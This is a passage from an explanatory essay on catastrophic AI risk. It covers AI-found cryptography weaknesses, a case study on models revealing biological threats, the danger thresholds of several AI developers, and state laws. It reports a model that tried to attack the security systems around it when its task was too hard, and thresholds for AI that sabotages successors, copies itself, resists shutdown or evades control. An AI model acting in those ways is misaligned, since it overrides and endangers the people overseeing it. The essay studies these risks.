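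Suppose a dangerous new technology appears every ten years on average, and protection takes five years to put in place. At any time, an average of 0.5 such technologies (0.1 × 5) will be without protection. If AI increases the pace to one a year and protection still takes five years, the average rises to five. If each unprotected technology causes an average of 0.01 catastrophes per year, the ten-year chance of catastrophe rises from about 5 percent to 39 percent. To keep it at about 5 percent, people would have to put protection in place within six months.

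The same AI can draw both white and gray balls. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a leading method of protecting data against future quantum computers, with results found by an internal research version of Claude. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems. The attack is a gray ball, and the other three results are white balls.

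The attack does not threaten anyone yet. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough "is not necessarily a cryptographic break". A panel of cryptographers explains in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the attack against the current US standards would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It would also take a large quantum computer. But the panel thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon.

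A separate discovery is more urgent. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

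This case clearly separates the draw from the opening of a vulnerability. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they always existed, and the draw came when the researchers found them. Attackers can't exploit them until they find them too or obtain the companies' methods. The companies plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If everyone else moved that fast and attackers were slow, the vulnerability might close before it fully opened.

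Secrecy probably won't protect the findings for long. Two laboratories made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, though the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Szilard faces the same problem in the "easy nukes" scenario. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI companies. She won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for her work on cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She wants researchers to be careful about what they disclose, but opposes slowing the research because adversaries would continue theirs.

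Her argument works well for cryptography, where defenders can replace a system once they know it is weak. It is less convincing for a discovery with no defense against it. If researchers found an easy way to make an incurable virus, knowing about it early would help only if somebody could use the time to prepare.

Even in cryptography, replacing the weak systems won't undo all the damage. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a December 2 advisory in which the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. New encryption can't protect messages they have already copied. According to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

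CIRG recommends building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one form of encryption with another. That would shorten the five years that protection takes in the example above. There is no equivalent for the human body, so a similar pace of discovery in biology would be much more dangerous. Broken encryption could cause enormous losses, but past cyberattacks have fallen far short of Bostrom's bar, and these discoveries look like gray balls.

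### Could an AI reveal a new biological threat?

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, tested this in 2024. He was one of the scientists preparing the warning about mirror bacteria, and before it came out, he asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if somebody created and released such a bacterium. None of them knew about the forthcoming report. Ten could use the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, two could use only the web, and everyone had an hour.

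The model did not help. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, reports these scores out of 100:

| Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 on average |
| Two biologists with only the web | 43 on average |
| A 2010 magazine article on a related organism | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
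| Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

Sonnet most often misled the biologists by saying the bacterium could not grow, and they largely accepted this. When Esvelt repeatedly asked for examples and told it to reconsider, while trying not to give away the answer, the same model worked out most of the danger. So it could reason about the threat, but only when questioned by someone who already knew what to look for.

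Esvelt proposes four stages on this basis. At the first, a model like Haiku can't reason about a new threat even with guidance from an expert who already knows about it. At the second, a model like Sonnet can do so with that guidance. At the third, a more capable model could reason about the threat for an expert who didn't know about it, and at the fourth, the most dangerous models could do so for an unskilled person. Sonnet had not drawn a new black ball for anyone, because the only person it helped already knew about the threat. The danger from AI as an inventor begins at the third stage, when a model can reveal a threat to experts who don't know about it.

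The experiment is very small, and Esvelt calls it a case study. He may have unintentionally given the model hints. AI models also graded the answers, using criteria drawn from the report. The tested models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about what the much stronger models of late 2026 could reveal. Nobody can simply repeat the test with the newer models, because the report is now public and a good answer might come from memory.

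Understanding the threat is also far from being able to create the organism, which may take decades. That delay has been fortunate in the case of mirror bacteria, because the scientists who wrote the warning were skeptical at first that such organisms could thrive in the wild, and it took a 299-page report to set out the case. Without that work, a well-meaning laboratory might one day have made mirror bacteria believing they were harmless, which would have been close to a Type-0 disaster. Instead, researchers identified what may be a black ball before anyone drew it from the urn, as Ćirković hopes they will do with others.

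A more capable AI could find such dangers earlier, but it might also describe them to somebody who wanted to use them. Esvelt suggests that biologists who privately know of a threat should test, under strict security, whether each new model can work it out. A model that succeeded only with their guidance would be a warning that later models might succeed without it. The developer could then add safeguards before releasing a model that could reveal the threat to anyone. But the warning might never come, because one model might fail even with an expert's guidance and the next might succeed without it.

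## Which reading do developers' danger thresholds and the law follow?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published thresholds for which test results would be bad enough to hold back a model's release, and California and New York have written definitions of catastrophic AI risk into law. These thresholds and definitions all mix the two readings. They mostly treat biological and chemical weapons as things AI helps a person make, and loss of control as something AI does by itself. Hacking appears in both categories.

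### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent".

OpenAI promised to revise the framework in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it was still using both levels in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories.

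The distinction between High and Critical is close to the one Brundage and colleagues drew between expanding existing threats and introducing new ones. The thresholds for biology and cybersecurity show that High and Critical don't correspond to the two readings.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a person with basic training make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help, using connected equipment |
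| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a general goal |

In cybersecurity, AI carries out the attack at both levels, which fits the direct-weapon reading. In biology, AI helps a person at the High level and in the first half of the Critical level. In the second half, the model runs the equipment, which comes close to letting a person cause an epidemic by typing a request.

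OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", its clearest example of the direct-weapon reading. The term means that a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. It applies whether somebody instructed the model or the model acted on its own, so it covers both a more capable ChaosGPT and an AI that nobody controls. OpenAI lists it as a research category, along with nuclear and radiological weapons, because it thinks its account of the danger is not developed enough for formal tracking.

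In September 2026, Astra became the first model to reach Critical in any category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways such a model could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody authorized. These need different protections, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't stop it from breaking into computers unasked. OpenAI therefore also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original task, while Astra never did.

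The framework's guideline for a Critical model is to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on August 28, and four days later announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Crossing the threshold changed OpenAI's actions, but OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were adequate.

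### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed this lower threshold.

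The higher threshold concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps only hundreds. This is almost the same as the substitution test described earlier in this reference. Both thresholds follow the threshold-lowering reading, since a person still makes the weapon and the pathogen or chemical does the killing.

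Anthropic's threshold for autonomous harm applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely, even if nobody dies at the time. In the near term, this is most likely to happen inside an AI company, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The policy also covers systems that somebody deliberately directs toward sabotage, so the AI need not have harmful goals of its own.

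A fourth threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. This threshold fits neither reading, because faster research could bring on every other danger sooner. None of the four thresholds specifically covers hacking, although Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of concerns about hacking.

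The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework set "critical capability levels" for its models. A model reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. It reached the level for autonomy if it understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, that the company couldn't rule out the model undermining human control.

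Google DeepMind revised this in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version merges the sections on misalignment and AI research and adds another set of levels for the company to track. The analysis describes the new version as an improvement, but says it still depends on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

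Anthropic's lower weapons threshold depends on what a particular kind of person could do with the model, while the 2025 Google DeepMind threshold depended on how much harm the model's help would add. Expected harm is the better measure in principle, because it accounts for both the number of extra attackers and the damage each could do. But nobody can calculate it with much confidence, whereas researchers can recruit science graduates and test what they can do with the model.

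### What the laws count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

1. Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
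2. Carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

The clause on weapons follows the threshold-lowering reading. The other two concern what the AI does itself.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, began with a somewhat different definition. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. One clause covered the creation or use of the same four kinds of weapon. The other covered an AI that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, including helping someone else commit one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's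 law.

The laws resemble the companies' thresholds partly because lawmakers built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' safety frameworks as a foundation for state laws and the European Union's AI Act. The state laws mainly require developers to publish these frameworks and report serious incidents, so a model that poses a catastrophic risk is not automatically illegal.

California's law has a gap between its weapons and cyberattack clauses. Suppose a person uses a chatbot's advice to shut down a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The weapons clause doesn't apply, because malicious software isn't one of the four kinds of weapon it covers. The cyberattack clause doesn't apply either, because a person directed the attack, as in most of the AI-assisted attacks in the public list of hacking incidents. Neither clause would cover expert help with a large conventional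 bomb.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both California's law and the European rules. It uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, but its hacking category is broader and includes models that lower the barriers for malicious people as well as models that automate attacks. A company following it would therefore have to consider the hospital case.

### Fifty deaths or 1.2 billion

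*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher threshold for catastrophe than California does. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The study asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

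| Bar | Deaths | Money | How many times more deaths Bostrom's bar requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | Over $1 billion | 24 million |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands, counting grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Hundreds of thousands |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | 1,200 |
| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 (about 7 million reported deaths) or worse | Not given | About 170 |
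| Bostrom's devastation | About 1.2 billion | Over half of world GDP for more than ten years | 1 |

Anthropic comes closest to Bostrom in another part of its policy, where it uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. It says there that it does not adopt California's definition, and it addresses the law's requirements in separate documents.

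The low legal bar is reasonable, because a government shouldn't wait for civilization to be at risk before it tries to prevent 50 deaths. But a "catastrophic risk" under California law may fall far short of a black ball. NotPetya caused about ten times the financial damage the law requires and had little effect on the world economy.

A low bar for each incident also helps against Type-1 dangers. In Bostrom's "very easy nukes" scenario, no single attack devastates civilization, so a law that counted only attacks killing 1.2 billion people would cover none of them, while California's bar would cover them all. California's bar would still not cover a large number of smaller attacks. A thousand separate incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 40,000 deaths, but none would reach 50.

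The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. We can't tell from their answers which reading worries them more, because the category for weapons and cyberattacks includes both people who use AI to design a bioweapon and people who deploy autonomous weapons. A separate category, "dangerous capabilities", covers AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Its estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5 percent, the highest of the five most severe risks.

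Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap and that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice. The estimates also summarize what the experts believe. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion, less than a tenth of a percent of one year's world GDP, would count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody, so the 21.5 percent figure is very weak evidence about the chance of drawing a black ball.

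### Dangers that no single threshold catches

Separate thresholds for each weapon can miss a model that helps a little with many weapons. Suppose ten weapons carry equal risk, and a developer holds back any model that doubles the risk from one of them. A model that doubles the risk from one weapon and doesn't affect the other nine raises total risk by 10 percent, and the developer holds it back. If another model increases the risk from all ten by half, total risk rises by 50 percent, but the developer releases it.

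Gains can also build up from one model to the next. If five successive models each make an attack 20 percent more likely to succeed than the model before, the attack becomes about 2.5 times (1.2^5) as likely to succeed, though no single step looks alarming. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares against a world with only the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines are sensible, but the tests have to use them too. A control group given today's internet may be reading material that earlier AI models wrote.

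A threshold for autonomy misses a different danger. A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus, but acts only when asked, could pass every test for sabotage, self-copying and resistance to shutdown. Conversely, an agent that refused every question about pathogens could still break into a power company. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test, even if it thinks one reading is much more likely to be right.

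The law and developers' tests miss some dangerous AI. California's law applies to broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AlphaFold took less than a ten-thousandth of that, so a specialized protein-design tool could fall outside the law even if it were far more useful to a weapons program than most chatbots. Small models on cheap chips can recognize targets for armed drones, but developers of large language models don't test for that.

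### Guard the model or the later stages?

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that the model is a good place to stop an attack. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defenses against misuse belong instead at the stages an attacker must still get through after using the model.

Their central reason is that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email to an employee could be marketing or the start of a fraud. A model would be useless if it refused every such request, and would help criminals if it allowed them all. The systems that scan incoming mail and block suspicious websites have more information, and they also work against criminals who write their own emails. For a biological weapon, the equivalent would be the companies that sell DNA and laboratory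 equipment, which can check who is ordering what.

Anthropic's policy gives this argument some unintended support. The company used to promise to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer and that those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development if careful ones stopped. By the same logic, if one company refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can go to another or download an open-weight model.

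Refusals are also imperfect. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, somebody who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915^10). The real figure could be much lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and can ban them.

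The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that one model can help attackers along too many routes for defenders to guard each one. In the earlier example with three older technologies, making one safe left two-thirds of the danger. Screening DNA orders does not stop nerve gas attacks, and nobody can screen for the ingredients of a weapon that an AI has not yet invented. If AI is itself the weapon, there may be no supplier to check. Defenses at the later stages would then have to protect the targets themselves, including every hospital and water utility with old computers.

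Amodei wants the law to guard the model. He proposes outside testing, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, that would let the government block or reverse a release. Reversing a release is realistic only for a closed model. He accepts that regulators often lack the information to write good rules, which is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025, but he thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

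Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case for weapons that need scarce materials, and for any danger that open-weight models already pose. Their case is weaker for a new ability that only one or two companies have, because guarding the model can protect every later stage for some months while defenders prepare. OpenAI planned to use Astra this way, giving its most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders. This delay does little for a water utility that can't update its equipment in that time.
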